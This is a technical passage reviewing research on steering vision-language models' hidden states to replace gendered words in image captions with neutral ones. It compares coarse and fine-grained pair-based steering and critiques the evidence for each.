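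Subtracting one concept from another cancels the offset from zero that hidden states share, but the cosine similarity between concepts still depends on it. In the two-dimensional example, adding 10 to the second number of every concept leaves all the distances and vectors between concepts unchanged. But the gendered ski slope concept, now at (6, 16), has a similarity of 0.967 with the indoor concept at (1, 10) and 0.956 with the ski slope at (1, 16), so the rule picks the wrong scene. Subtracting the overall average before comparing the concepts would remove this dependence, as would matching by distance.

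Khayatan and colleagues also describe a way to select vectors by their effects instead of by similarity. They apply each candidate vector, count how much more often each answer appears, and prefer vectors that increase a few answers more than the rest. In a test with about 1,000 questions about images, they found vectors between concepts that led specifically to "No", "4" or "Red", and others that led to two related answers, such as "Yellow" and "Orange". For captions, they found vectors associated with words such as "holding" and "black".

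The side effects varied between vectors. The vector towards "No" added 181 "No" answers and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on questions that did not call for yes or no. The vector towards "Red" added 162 "Red" answers, but accuracy on questions about colours, objects and similar matters fell by about 38 percentage points. A large drop is not surprising, because the researchers applied each vector to every question, but it does show that subtracting one concept from another does not by itself make the vector selective. Khayatan and colleagues chose their gender vectors by similarity, not by this test of effects.

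### The number of concepts

With k = 1, each set has a single concept, the average of its hidden states, so the pair vector is identical to the coarse vector. If every hidden state is its own concept, the method matches individual photos, and the vectors reflect all the accidental differences between the two photos in a pair. The choice of k is a compromise between averaging over too much and too little.

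Going from 420 gendered samples to 84 per concept increases the random error of each average by a factor of about 2.2, if the spread stays the same. Clustering reduces the spread within each group, so the real increase should be smaller. The neutral concepts are a greater concern because they have only 40 samples on average, and probably fewer in the smallest clusters, so some of them may be fairly noisy.

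A small k can also put men and women in the same concept. Suppose "man" is at +1 on an axis from female to male, "woman" is at −1 and "person" is at 0. If three quarters of the people in a skiing concept are men, its centre is at +0.5, and the vector to the neutral concept is −0.5. This vector moves "man" only halfway to "person" and moves "woman" further away, to −1.5. The two words need opposite corrections, which is also a problem for the coarse vector, and clustering by scene doesn't solve it unless "person" also lies to one side of the axis.

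The available tests offer only indirect guidance on choosing k. For their analysis of single words, Parekh and colleagues used 20 concepts, roughly the smallest number that halved the error in reconstructing the hidden states. Khayatan and colleagues tried to reproduce the effects of further training by shifting concepts, and found that varying the number of concepts from 5 to 60 made little difference. Neither test measured how well a vector replaces gendered words. K-means can give different clusters depending on its starting centres, so repeating each run several times makes comparisons between values of k more reliable.

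### Other ways to match clusters

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, apply a similar idea to text-only language models. They argue that one average direction corrects some inputs too much and others too little. Their method clusters the hidden activations for wanted and unwanted responses into two to six groups each, then matches the groups one to one. It selects the matching whose steering vectors have the highest average cosine similarity with each other. With five groups on each side, there are only 120 possible matchings, so the method can check them all.

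This rule depends only on differences between concepts, so a common offset does not affect it. In the two-dimensional example, the correct matching gives (−2, 0) and (−5, 0), which point in the same direction. The reverse matching gives (−2, 6) and (−5, −6), which have a cosine similarity of −0.53. The rule therefore selects the correct matching even with 10 added to every scene value. It may work less well for gender if some clusters contain mostly men and others mostly women, because the correct vectors may then point in different directions.

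Wang and colleagues tested their method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its score, the rate of truthful answers multiplied by the rate of informative ones, was on average 9.9% higher than that of the best method that applies the same intervention to every input. This is good evidence that several vectors can work better than one, but the test covered truthfulness in text, not the choice of words in captions.

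*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) matches each source cluster to several target clusters rather than just one. It does this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible. Clusters that fit poorly get less weight, which is more principled than forcing a match where none exists.

Transport that must match cluster sizes exactly can send part of a concept to the wrong neutral concept. In the two-dimensional example, half of the gendered samples are on the ski slope, but only 20% of the neutral ones are. Three fifths of the gendered ski slope concept would therefore have to go to the neutral indoor concept, and its average destination would be (1, 2.4), which is neutral but more than halfway indoors. The method in the paper treats the sizes as flexible, which should reduce the problem.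 Matching each concept with its closest neutral one avoids the problem because it ignores the sizes.

A single vector is sometimes enough. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) points out that if the two sets are bell-shaped clouds with the same spread in every direction, adding the difference between their averages moves one onto the other with the least total change. It also notes that this vector remains a strong baseline on broad benchmarks, and that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse a request. The gain from pairs should therefore depend on how strongly the gendered hidden states divide into groups that need different corrections.

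### Other uses of the term "fine-grained"

Researchers use "fine-grained steering" for several different methods, so a result under that name may have little to do with pairs of concepts. Even Khayatan and colleagues use the term in two ways. They call their vectors from "yes" to "no" and from "white" to "black" fine-grained because each targets one specific answer, but they compute these vectors with the coarse formula and apply them to every question. Those results are evidence about single vectors with narrow targets. Only the gender experiment compares a single vector with vectors between matched concepts.

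*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering can match or beat written instructions for broad requests, but falls well behind as requests become more detailed. Steering may therefore be less suited to narrow goals such as replacing one word, although the tests covered personality, sentiment and language features, not captions. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) uses "fine-grained" to mean changing individual numbers in the model's internal state. It argues that steering a whole block of numbers mixes helpful changes with harmful ones, and reports better results from changing far fewer numbers.

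Other methods vary the steering from token to token. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) aims to stop vision-language models from describing things that are not in the image. It uses a fixed direction at each layer and adjusts the strength at every step, based on the difference between the model's predictions with and without the image. For gendered words, this could limit the correction at tokens that don't need it, but it would still steer "man" and "boy" in the same direction.

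Parekh and colleagues, in *Learning to Steer*, compute a vector for each input instead of one for each concept. During training, they add two contrasting instructions to the same image and question, and subtract one of the resulting hidden states from the other. A small network then learns to predict this difference from the original input alone, so new inputs don't need these instructions. The vector can fit a particular photo more closely than a vector for one of five concepts could. But the method adds the same vector at every token of the answer, including those for clothing, objects and places.

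## How the vector is chosen for each token

Fine-grained steering has a separate vector for each gendered concept, so it needs a rule for choosing among them. Most words in a caption need no vector. In "A man riding a dirt bike on a beach", only "man" needs to change, and applying a shift towards "person" at "bike" or "beach" could damage the caption.

While the model writes a caption, Khayatan and colleagues apply a vector "based on the category of the token being generated", so that only the relevant gendered concepts change. They don't define the categories or explain how to find the category of a token the model has not yet written.

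### The timing problem

The rule for choosing the vector depends on the next token, but steering changes the hidden state at layer 20, before the model has finished computing that token. For example, after LLaVA has written "A", the hidden state at that position still has to pass through the last 12 of the model's 32 layers before "man" can be identified as the most probable next token.

One position later, the word is known because "man" is now part of the input, but it can no longer be replaced. A vector added at this position can only affect later words, such as "his".

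Every word in a caption therefore has two hidden states at a given layer, one at the position that produces it and one at the position that takes it as input, so "the hidden state at 'man'" could mean either. Khayatan and colleagues number the positions so that state p produces token p. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh and colleagues number them so that state p takes in token p and produces token p + 1. Anyone repeating the method should build the concepts from the states that produce the word, because those are the states that steering has to change. The other states come after the model has read "man", so a concept built from them may not resemble the state that is about to produce the word.

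### Three ways to apply the rule

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to have the model caption the image without steering first, then have a program search the caption for words on the gendered list. If the program finds one, it picks the gendered concept closest to the hidden state that produced the word, and the model captions the image again with that concept's vector. Captions without a gendered word stay unchanged, which coarse steering cannot guarantee.

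If the steering also affects earlier positions, the second caption may differ from the first before it reaches the gendered word, which might then come later or not appear at all. Keeping the words before it fixed and restarting from that point avoids this. The method also depends on the word list. A search using Khayatan and colleagues' list would miss "guy" and "his" but would match the "male" in "a male lion".

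Another option is to choose the vector as the model writes the caption. For each token, the program compares the hidden state at layer 20 with all the gendered and neutral concepts. If the nearest concept is gendered, the program adds that concept's vector, and otherwise it does nothing. With five concepts of each kind, the comparison takes about 41,000 multiplications per token, while the model takes roughly 7 billion. The model only has to write the caption once.

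Every hidden state has a nearest concept, including one that is about to produce "beach". If the concepts come only from words for people, the rule may well assign that state to a gendered concept and steer it. A maximum distance would help, as would extra clusters for other kinds of words. Parekh and colleagues mention an alternative from text-only models that scales the steering vector according to the input's similarity to a stored condition vector. But that method always steers in the same direction, so it would not choose between pairs.

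The nearest concept can also be the wrong one for words about people. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the model writes a gendered word whenever the first number is above 2, and the gendered and neutral ski slope concepts are at (6, 6) and (1, 6). A hidden state at (3, 6) produces a gendered word, but it is 3 units from the gendered concept and 2 from the neutral one. The rule would leave the hidden state unchanged, and the caption would stay gendered. A boundary fitted to the words the model writes would be more accurate than one halfway between the cluster centres.

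The remaining option is to act on the model's most likely next token. The model completes the step as usual, and a program checks whether that token is on the gendered list. If it is, the program goes back to layer 20, adds the vector at the latest position and reruns the last 12 layers there. The rerun requires a little over a third of the normal computation for one token. Choosing which vector to add still requires a comparison with the gendered concepts.

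This check relies on the model's own choice of word, so it is much less likely to steer "beach" by mistake. It works less well for words that span several tokens. If the model splits "gentleman" into pieces, the first piece will not match the list, and by the time the word is complete, part of it is already in the caption. If the model samples its words instead of always taking the most probable one, the program must check the sampled token. The rerun may also produce "guy" or "woman" instead of a neutral word, and the program then has to try again with a larger α or a different vector.

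Captioning twice and checking the next token give identical results if the model always takes the most probable token, the second caption keeps the earlier words fixed, and both methods steer only the position that produces the gendered word. Captioning twice has an advantage when the steering should also cover the image and the instruction, because the first run reveals the gendered word before the second run starts.

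### Evidence about the rule in the original experiment

Khayatan and colleagues' written descriptions do not make clear which of these methods they used, if any. In the main paper, they explain how they pair the concepts but not how they pick a vector during captioning, and their project page only repeats the formulas. They have published code in a repository called xl-vlms, named in the first version of their paper and again in Parekh and colleagues' *Learning to Steer*. Anyone who wants to reproduce the gender results would need to confirm the rule in that code.

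In one published example, the caption begins "A young boy with curly hair" before steering and "A child with curly hair" after. A method that acts only when a gendered word is next would have left "young" in place and probably produced "A young child", so the steering must have had an effect earlier. This is consistent with a vector applied to the whole caption, and also with the nearest-concept rule, since the state that produces "young" may already be close to a concept for boys. Khayatan and colleagues don't specify whether the example comes from coarse steering, where an early effect would be expected, or from fine-grained steering.

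### Which positions to steer

Khayatan and colleagues also tested which positions should receive the vector. They used the change from "white" to "black" in answers to questions about images, and compared four settings across the layers of the model:

- all positions, including the visual tokens, the instruction and the generated answer
- all text positions, but not the visual tokens
- the generated tokens only
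- the generated tokens and the last token of the prompt.

Steering all positions had the largest effect, followed by steering all the text. Steering only the generated tokens had little effect, but also steering the last token of the prompt restored much of it.

Given the timing problem, the weak result for generated tokens is expected. The model produces a one-word answer from the last position of the prompt, so steering that starts with the generated tokens comes one position too late, after "white" is already written. The result therefore doesn't show that steering generated tokens works poorly in general.

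Captions usually begin with "A", and the model produces "man" from the position of "A", which is itself a generated token. Steering only the generated tokens can therefore still change "man" to "person". *Learning to Steer* gives some support for this, because its formula adds the vector only at generated tokens and the method visibly changes LLaVA's long captions. Khayatan and colleagues show the comparison only for "white" and "black", so it is at best a rough guide to how much of the effect on gendered words would remain.

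Steering the visual tokens can affect the caption because attention lets each position take in information from earlier ones. If steering changes the visual tokens at layer 20, the position that produces "man" can pick up the change in any of the 12 layers that follow. There is no more attention after the last layer, so steering there affects the next word only through the position that produces it. LLaVA's main question-answering results come from steering at the last layer, where adding the vector at every position is equivalent to adding it at that one position. Its captions come from steering at layer 20, where the choice of positions affects the output.

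This conflicts with choosing a vector for each token. The model processes the image and the instruction before it writes the first word, so there is not yet a token whose category could determine the vector. A vector added to the visual tokens also affects the whole caption, including "dirt bike" and "beach". Changing the vector for each word would be possible but slow. Models normally store their results for earlier positions and compute only the newest one at each step, but with a new vector, LLaVA would have to recompute the last 12 layers for several hundred visual tokens.

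Steering every position, as Khayatan and colleagues report doing in the main paper, is therefore hard to combine with a vector that depends on the token being generated. They may have made an exception for gender, or chosen one vector per caption and applied it at every position. One vector would work for a photo of one person, but in a photo of a man next to a girl, it would be wrong for one of them. Steering only the positions that produce gendered words would handle both people but would lose whatever the visual tokens contribute. A larger α might make up for some of that loss.

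The largest effect is also not necessarily the best. The vector from "white" to "black" changed many answers other than "white", and steering more positions could add to such errors. *Gradient-based Attribution for Inference-Time Steering of LLMs and VLMs* (2025) argues more generally that applying the same shift at every token can overcorrect and make the output less fluent or less accurate. It instead uses the model's output scores to find the input tokens that contribute most to an unwanted answer. For the dirt bike photo, this could show whether "man" comes mainly from the visual tokens of the rider or those of the motorcycle, and steering could then concentrate on the motorcycle.

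The right positions to steer also depend on the purpose. The experiments in *text steers vision* use vectors from text to improve a model's visual reasoning and never steer the output token. That choice would be a poor fit for a method meant only to replace one output word.

### Constant and conditional steering

The closest comparison of selection rules is in *debiaSAE* (Sasse, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 version of the paper tests five rules on two PaliGemma 2 vision-language models, each with 10 billion parameters. One model accepts images 224 pixels across, and the other accepts images 448 pixels across.

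Sasse and colleagues took their steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, small networks that convert a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Each number is the activation of one feature, and researchers describe a feature by the kinds of tokens that activate it. Every feature also has a direction, which can serve as a steering vector. Sasse and colleagues hand-picked 12 features whose descriptions mentioned fairness, gender equality or similar ideas. If d is the direction of a feature, a its activation at a token and c a chosen coefficient, the five rules are as follows.

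- Constant steering adds c·d at every token.
- Per-token steering adds c·d only at tokens where a is above a threshold.
- Per-input steering adds c·d at every token, provided that a is above the threshold for at least one of them.
- Clamping adds d at every token, scaled by the sum of a and c.
- Conditional clamping does the same, but only where a is above a threshold.

All of these rules can be applied during generation, because each one depends at most on the hidden states already computed. Per-token steering is similar to the nearest-concept rule, but it uses the activation of a feature instead of the distance to a concept.

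VisoGender, a set of about 700 photos of people at work, tests whether a model can match a pronoun to the right person. Some photos show only the worker, and others also show a second person, such as a doctor's patient. The task was multiple choice, and the model had to answer with the letter of the correct caption. Sasse and colleagues also wrote a misleading version of each question, which misstated the gender of the people in the photo. The table shows the accuracy without steering and with the best setting for each combination.

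| Image size | Questions | Unsteered (%) | Best rule | Steered (%) |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 224 | One person | 58.2 | Clamping | 69.2 |
| 224 | Two people | 61.7 | Clamping | 64.9 |
| 224 | One person, misleading | 52.4 | Constant | 67.8 |
| 224 | Two people, misleading | 50.1 | Constant | 55.3 |
| 448 | One person | 54.6 | Constant | 70.9 |
| 448 | Two people | 57.1 | Clamping | 65.8 |
| 448 | One person, misleading | 50.7 | Constant | 62.1 |
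| 448 | Two people, misleading | 49.0 | Constant | 53.5 |

Constant steering won five of the eight rows and clamping won three. None of the three conditional rules won any.

This is only weak evidence against choosing a vector for each token of a caption. The model answers with a single letter, so steering can't damage other words, and avoiding that damage is the main advantage of a selective rule. The conditional rules may also have rarely applied, since a feature for "terms related to gender dynamics and equity" need not be active when a model processes a photo of a doctor. The table lists only the winner of each row, so a conditional rule could have come a close second.

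The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because Sasse and colleagues chose the best of many features, rules and coefficients separately for each row. Several of the steered results are not far above the 50% that guessing would score.

The same feature was best in seven of the eight rows, but its best coefficient was +40 under constant steering and −40 under clamping. By the definitions above, these settings push the hidden state in opposite directions unless the feature's activation is above 40. If both directions can improve accuracy, the improvement may have little to do with the feature's meaning.

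Constant steering also sometimes overcorrected, because adding the same amount everywhere can push the model past neutral. On the misleading questions about one person, the smaller-image model's accuracy gap went from 0.85 in favour of men to 0.36 in favour of women, where 0 means equal accuracy. On the misleading questions about two people, the gap went from 0.90 in favour of men to 0.53 in favour of women.

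### Predicting a vector for each input

*Learning to Steer* avoids the timing problem by choosing the vector before the model writes anything. A small network chooses it using the hidden state at the last token of the question or instruction, by which point the model has processed the image. The network has two layers with 100 hidden units between them and trains in about a minute on a single graphics card.

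Parekh and colleagues tested this on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in an image. Half the questions ask about objects that are not there, so a model that invents objects will often wrongly answer "yes". To get the training vectors, they made LLaVA begin its response once with the correct answer and once with the incorrect one, and subtracted the resulting hidden states. They also applied such vectors directly to the test questions. This requires knowing the correct answer, so it isn't possible in practice, but it indicates how much a perfect prediction could achieve.

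| Absent objects in the questions | Unsteered | Average vector | Predicted vector | Vector from the correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.877 | 0.899 |
| Common | 0.802 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.883 |
| Likely in the scene | 0.770 | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.834 |

The predicted vector improved accuracy in all three sets by 2 to 4 percentage points. The average vector reduced it slightly. With random objects, it did no better than a random vector of the same length, which scored 0.837.

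Parekh and colleagues attribute the average vector's failure to the variety of objects in the questions. The design of the test probably contributes too. Half the vectors lead from "yes" to "no" and half from "no" to "yes", so the part that controls the answer largely cancels out in the average. This makes the test close to a worst case for a single vector. Choosing a vector for each input should help less with gendered words if their corrections have more in common.

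The safety experiments in the same paper support this, because choosing a vector for each input helped where the inputs needed different responses. Nearly all requests about harmful activities call for the same change, towards a refusal. On these requests, one average refusal vector gave an unsafe-response score of 0.089, compared with 0.082 for the predicted vectors, and the difference was not statistically significant. On questions about law, money and health, the model should recommend an expert. It did so in 28% of answers with the refusal vector and 40% with the predicted vectors.

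On 500 COCO images, the predicted vectors also reduced two measures of invented objects in captions by about one percentage point each. In one example, unsteered LLaVA described "a man" on cross-country skis and later called him "he". With steering, it described "a person" and used "they", although the vector was meant only to prevent invented objects. Making a model more cautious about what an image shows may also make it more cautious about gender. However, another steered caption still described a tennis player as "the man" and mentioned the racket in "his hand".

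One could adapt the method to gender by pairing each training image with two captions that differ only in the gendered word, and training the network to predict the difference between their hidden states. The vector would then suit the particular photo, and clusters and matching would be unnecessary. However, the whole caption would still get one vector, so a photo of a man and a girl would get a compromise between two corrections. The network could instead predict a new vector at every token. It would then have to learn to predict a vector close to zero for "bike" and "beach", so the training data would need to include such words.

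*SteerVLM* (2025) replaces the stored vectors with a small module that adjusts the hidden states while the model runs, using pairs of prompts that describe the desired behaviour and its opposite. The module could learn when to intervene as well as how, but unlike Khayatan and colleagues' method, it needs training.

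## The experiment that compared coarse and fine-grained steering

Khayatan and colleagues compared coarse and fine-grained steering at replacing gendered words in captions of COCO images, counting how many words each method neutralized. Fine-grained steering neutralized more in all three models. This seems to be the only direct comparison on gendered words, so the case for fine-grained steering depends heavily on the experiment's design.

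### Design

The researchers compared captions from LLaVA-1.5, Idefics2 and Qwen2-VL-Instruct before and after steering. They set α = 1 for both methods and used five concepts (k = 5) for the fine-grained one. For each method, they reported a conversion count, the number of gendered terms that became neutral.

The experiment uses the same two word lists as before, with eight gendered words, such as "man" and "girl", and eight neutral ones, such as "person" and "child". Khayatan and colleagues built the vectors only from photos whose human and model captions both contained a word from the same list. They don't specify whether they also applied this rule to the test captions. If they did, the test left out every photo for which the human wrote only "person" and the model wrote "man", which are the photos where a correction is easiest to justify.

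According to the main paper, the experiment used the COCO test set. According to the supplement, the steering experiments in general used vectors from training images and results from the validation set, with 3,000 random images for COCO. Either way, the method was tested on images that were not used to create the vectors.

### Results

| Model | Gendered terms | Coarse | Fine-grained | Gain (points) |
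|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 794 | 232 (29%) | 632 (80%) | 50 |
| Idefics2 | 815 | 237 (29%) | 315 (39%) | 10 |
| Qwen2-VL-Instruct | 926 | 134 (14%) | 300 (32%) | 18 |

The gain from fine-grained steering varies so much across the three models that an average would be misleading. LLaVA accounts for 400 of the 644 extra conversions. Even with fine-grained steering, 500 of 815 terms stayed gendered in Idefics2 and 626 of 926 in Qwen2-VL, so anyone who needed neutral captions from either model would also need another method.

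### Why the models may differ

The number of images used to build the vectors doesn't explain the pattern. LLaVA had the fewest images but by far the highest fine-grained conversion rate, while Qwen2-VL had the most images and the lowest rate with both methods.

Idefics2 and Qwen2-VL aren't hard to steer in general, either. When Khayatan and colleagues steered answers to questions about images from "yes" to "no", the vector added 907 "no" answers in Idefics2 and 901 in Qwen2-VL, compared with 828 in LLaVA. The side effects differed much more. On questions whose answers weren't yes, no or a number, accuracy fell by 2 points in LLaVA, 12 in Idefics2 and 34 in Qwen2-VL, which began to answer many of these questions with yes or no. All three models used α = 1, although at different layers, so the same α can have much larger side effects in one model than in another.

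The choice of layer may also matter. Layer 20 worked best for LLaVA's captions, but the researchers don't report which layer they used for the other two models. A poor choice would lower both counts for a model, but the comparison between the two methods on that model would still be fair unless they work best at different layers. Choosing the layer separately for each model and method, on validation images, would settle this.

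Gendered concepts may need more varied corrections in LLaVA than in Idefics2. Anyone with the vectors could check this by comparing their lengths and cosine similarities within each model. If a model's five pair vectors are almost equal, a single average should work nearly as well as separate vectors. Very different vectors in LLaVA and similar ones in Idefics2 would be good evidence that fine-grained steering works for the intended reason.

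### Equal strength but perhaps unequal vectors

Both methods used α = 1, but the comparison may not be fair because their shifts may differ in size. The size of each shift is α‖s‖, where s is the steering vector, and Khayatan and colleagues don't report the lengths of their vectors.

There is some reason to expect the coarse vector to be shorter. Apart from the shift due to a different mix of scenes, it is a weighted average of the pair vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions cancels part of their length. If pᵢ is the share of gendered samples in concept i and sᵢ is that concept's pair vector, then

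‖Σ pᵢ sᵢ‖ ≤ Σ pᵢ ‖sᵢ‖,

and the two sides are equal only if all the pair vectors point the same way. For example, suppose five equally common pair vectors all have length 1, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Their average has length √0.6, or about 0.77. Coarse steering would then need α = 1.3 to make an equally large shift.

Random error also makes the pair vectors longer, because they come from fewer samples. But the difference in the mix of scenes can outweigh both effects, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, where the coarse vector has length 3.9 and the pair vectors average 3.5. It is therefore unclear which kind was longer in the experiment, though a few lines of code would be enough to find out.

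Some of the gain may come just from stronger steering. If the coarse vector at α = 1 falls just short of putting "person" ahead of "man", the result counts as a failure, even though a slightly larger multiplier would have succeeded.

Khayatan and colleagues report gender results only at α = 1. They did vary α when steering caption style, and those tests are the best support for their choice. Larger values produced more words of the target style, but above α = 1 the captions' CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, dropped sharply. Some of the output only repeated one or two words. If the gender vector behaves the same way, coarse steering could not be made much stronger without making the captions worse. Setting α = 1 is also a natural choice because it moves the average of one group exactly onto the average of the other.

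But the style vectors come from different data, and there is no evidence that the gender vector reaches its limit at the same point. A fairer test would run both methods at several strengths, plot conversions against a measure of caption quality, and compare the methods where quality is equal. In *GGSS*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) did part of this for a different kind of debiasing. They ran every method on each model at five strengths between 0.25 and 1.5, and compared each method at its best setting.

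Another option is to give all the vectors the same length. *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time* (2024) normalizes the difference between two sets of activations before using it as a direction. The multiplier alone then determines the size of the shift.

### Two changes at once

Coarse steering adds one vector throughout, while fine-grained steering uses several vectors and adds them only at selected points. The counts aren't enough to determine which of these two differences produced the gain.

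A supporter of the method could argue that the vectors, rather than the positions where they were added, explain the result. Adding a vector in fewer places should mainly protect the rest of the caption, and in Khayatan and colleagues' own test of positions, steering fewer of them had less effect. This argument is fairly convincing unless the program locates the gendered word, either by reading the unsteered caption first or by checking each word before the model outputs it. Coarse steering doesn't have that information. Adding the coarse vector at exactly the same tokens as the pair vectors and counting again would separate the two explanations.

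The experiment also has no control for the pairing of gendered and neutral concepts. Random vectors are the usual control in this field, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that one had almost no effect on gender in Qwen2-VL. An arbitrary disturbance is therefore unlikely to turn 80% of LLaVA's gendered words into neutral ones. But a random vector only tests whether the direction matters. It can't test the claim about fine-grained steering, which is that each gendered concept needs its own neutral match.

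Two other controls would test that claim:

- **Shuffled matches.** Keep the clusters, but lead each gendered concept to a neutral concept chosen at random. If the conversion count stays the same, the similarity of the match contributes nothing to it.
- **Random groups.** Divide the gendered and neutral samples into five groups each at random instead of by k-means. Every group average is then close to the overall average, so each pair vector is roughly the coarse vector plus noise. The count should fall back to the coarse level.

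The shuffled control might well convert as many words as the real method, because any neutral concept could make "person" or "child" more likely. A close match may help mostly by keeping the scene intact, which a conversion count doesn't measure.

### Chance

The main paper calls fine-grained steering "significantly more effective" but reports no statistical test, error bars or repeated runs. The published counts allow a rough test of one source of random variation, the choice of test captions.

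The difference is smallest for Idefics2. Both methods steered the same 815 terms, so the difference depends only on terms that one method converted and the other did not. There are at most 237 + 315 = 552 of these. If the methods were equally good, each of these terms would be equally likely to favour either method, and the difference would have a standard error of at most √552, or about 23.5. The actual difference of 78 is 3.3 times that maximum.

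This treats the terms as independent, although two terms in one caption may change together. Even if all 552 terms came in pairs that changed together, the difference would still be 2.3 standard errors. The choice of captions is therefore unlikely to explain the Idefics2 result, and even less likely to explain the much larger differences in the other two models.

The calculation doesn't account for randomness in how the vectors are built, including the choice of starting centres for k-means. A gain of 10 points might shrink or grow noticeably with another set of clusters. Repeating the procedure about ten times, with new starting centres and new training images, would show how much. The coarse vector should vary less because it doesn't depend on clusters.

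The three results are good evidence about the models tested but only weak evidence about other models. If each method were equally likely to do better on any given model, fine-grained steering would still do better on all three in one experiment out of eight.

### What counted as a conversion

The paper's results table gives the number of gendered terms "converted to neutral terms", which could be counted in several ways. A program could count a conversion whenever a listed gendered word disappears, or only when a listed neutral word also appears. Under the stricter second rule, replacing a gendered word with "skier" would not count, because "skier" is not on the neutral list.

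Khayatan and colleagues' three examples that show both methods illustrate the difference.

| Original word | Coarse | Fine-grained | Gendered word gone? | Listed neutral word present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | skier | skier | both methods | neither |
| boy | boy | child | fine-grained only | fine-grained only |
| woman | woman | tennis player | fine-grained only | neither |

Under the looser rule, fine-grained steering scores 3 out of 3 and coarse steering scores 1 out of 3. Under the stricter rule, they score 1 and 0. Fine-grained steering does better under both rules, but the success rates depend heavily on the rule. The researchers present "skier" as a success, so they may have used the looser rule or checked some captions by hand.

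The looser rule would also accept changes that are not neutral, because the gendered list has no pronouns, no plurals such as "men" and "girls", and no words for relatives such as "mother". If steering turned "man" into "guy", or "a woman" into "a mother", the rule would count the gendered word as removed. A caption could also lose "man" and keep "his".

The experiment uses the same list of gendered words for both methods, so gaps in the list should not favour either one if both produce unlisted gendered words equally often. That is probable but untested. Recounting the same captions with a longer list would be easy, and people who don't know which method produced each caption could check a sample.

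Gendered words can be miscounted if a program searches for strings of letters instead of whole words, because "woman" contains "man", "female" contains "male", and the neutral word "human" contains "man". Such a program would count every "woman" twice and treat "human" as gendered. Anyone repeating the experiment should match whole words and check whether the original code does.

The count also covers only changes to captions that started with a gendered term, so it would miss a caption that went from "person" to "man". This could happen if a concept contains both men and women, since the same vector may then push some captions in the wrong direction. A complete report would give the number of changes in both directions for each method, along with the number that occur when the model captions the images a second time without steering. The number without steering should be zero if the model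 always picks the most probable token.

### Terms, images and captions

The totals in the results don't match the numbers of gendered samples in the supplement. LLaVA has 794 terms but 420 samples, Idefics2 has 815 and 446, and Qwen2-VL has 926 and 534.

This may not be an error. The sample figures count images that passed the filter for building the vectors, while the totals count words in the captions that the researchers steered. One caption can contain several gendered terms, and the researchers may not have filtered the test images. The totals are also plausible for a test on 3,000 images, the number in the supplement's general description. With that many images, LLaVA would have used about 26 gendered terms per 100 captions. Burns and colleagues' count of words for people in COCO implies at least 24 per 100 in the human captions.

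The number of captions behind each total is still uncertain, which affects how to read the percentages. A caption is neutral only when all of its gendered terms have changed. If each term in Idefics2's captions had an independent 39% chance of conversion, a caption with two terms would become fully neutral only about 15% of the time. The share of captions with no gendered words left would be more useful to anyone using the method.

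### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of the gender experiment, either on the original models or on models from 2025 and 2026. Khayatan and colleagues' project page adds no gender results.

The closest later comparison is by Sun and colleagues, who tested Qwen3-VL-4B, Pixtral-12B and two versions of LLaVA-1.6. Their method uses photos of faces that differ only in perceived race or gender to find the directions in which the visual tokens vary with that attribute. It then rotates each token away from those directions without changing its length. A gate makes the rotation stronger for tokens that carry more of the attribute, so the method is selective, though it has no concepts or pairs.

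One of their tests isolates the effect of the gate, which the original experiment does not do. They asked Qwen3-VL about the salary of the person pictured and measured how much its answers differed by race. The score was 14.6 without steering, 5.6 with steering at every token, and 2.4 with the same steering and the gate. But the gate needed careful tuning. Five of the twelve settings they tried gave worse scores than no gate, and the 2.4 comes from the best setting.

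The gender test asked the models to name the occupation of nurses and doctors. The table shows the gap between men and women in how often a model answered "nurse", where 0 means no gap. Mean shift, the method most similar to coarse steering, uses a classifier to guide a shift between averages. Uniform projection removes gender directions from every visual token in the same way.

| Method | Pixtral-12B | LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) | LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | Qwen3-VL-4B |
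|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsteered | 0.425 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.400 |
| Mean shift | 0.425 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Uniform projection | 0.350 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.175 |

The mean shift barely reduced the gap in any model, and three other versions of it did no better. The researchers chose the strength of each from five values, but picked one value for the race and gender tests together. This supports the view that a single average shift works poorly for gender, and that its poor result in the original experiment was not just due to an unlucky choice of α.

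The uniform projection complicates that conclusion because it treats every token alike, yet it matched the selective method in both LLaVA models and beat it in Qwen3-VL. A uniform method can work well if it removes the right directions, so coarse steering may be a poor baseline for judging whether fine-grained steering needs its pairs. However, these tests steered only visual tokens and scored one-word answers, so the ranking could differ for captions.

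Sun and colleagues also give an example of a fuller analysis. They resampled the test items to get confidence intervals, tested each difference for statistical significance, and repeated the comparison, choosing the steering strength on half of the identities and testing it on the other half.

Other work on gendered wording does not address the comparison between coarse and fine-grained steering. *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time* reports fewer mentions of gender in text about COCO images, using LLaVA and Llama 3 models. Lin and colleagues made captions from LLaVA models more neutral by projecting out gender directions. Both show that changing a model's internal state can reduce gendered wording, but neither matches gendered concepts with neutral ones.

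A replication would not take much work or compute, because the method requires no training and the original code is public. Running it on a recent model such as Qwen3-VL, at several steering strengths and with the shuffled matches as a control, would answer most of the questions that the original counts leave open.

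## Whether the rest of the caption stays the same

Counting converted words doesn't measure whether the rest of the caption stays the same. Steering that turned "a man in a red jacket" into "a person" would score as well as steering that produced "a person in a red jacket". The lost detail matters to someone who can't see the photo, because they can't tell that anything is missing.

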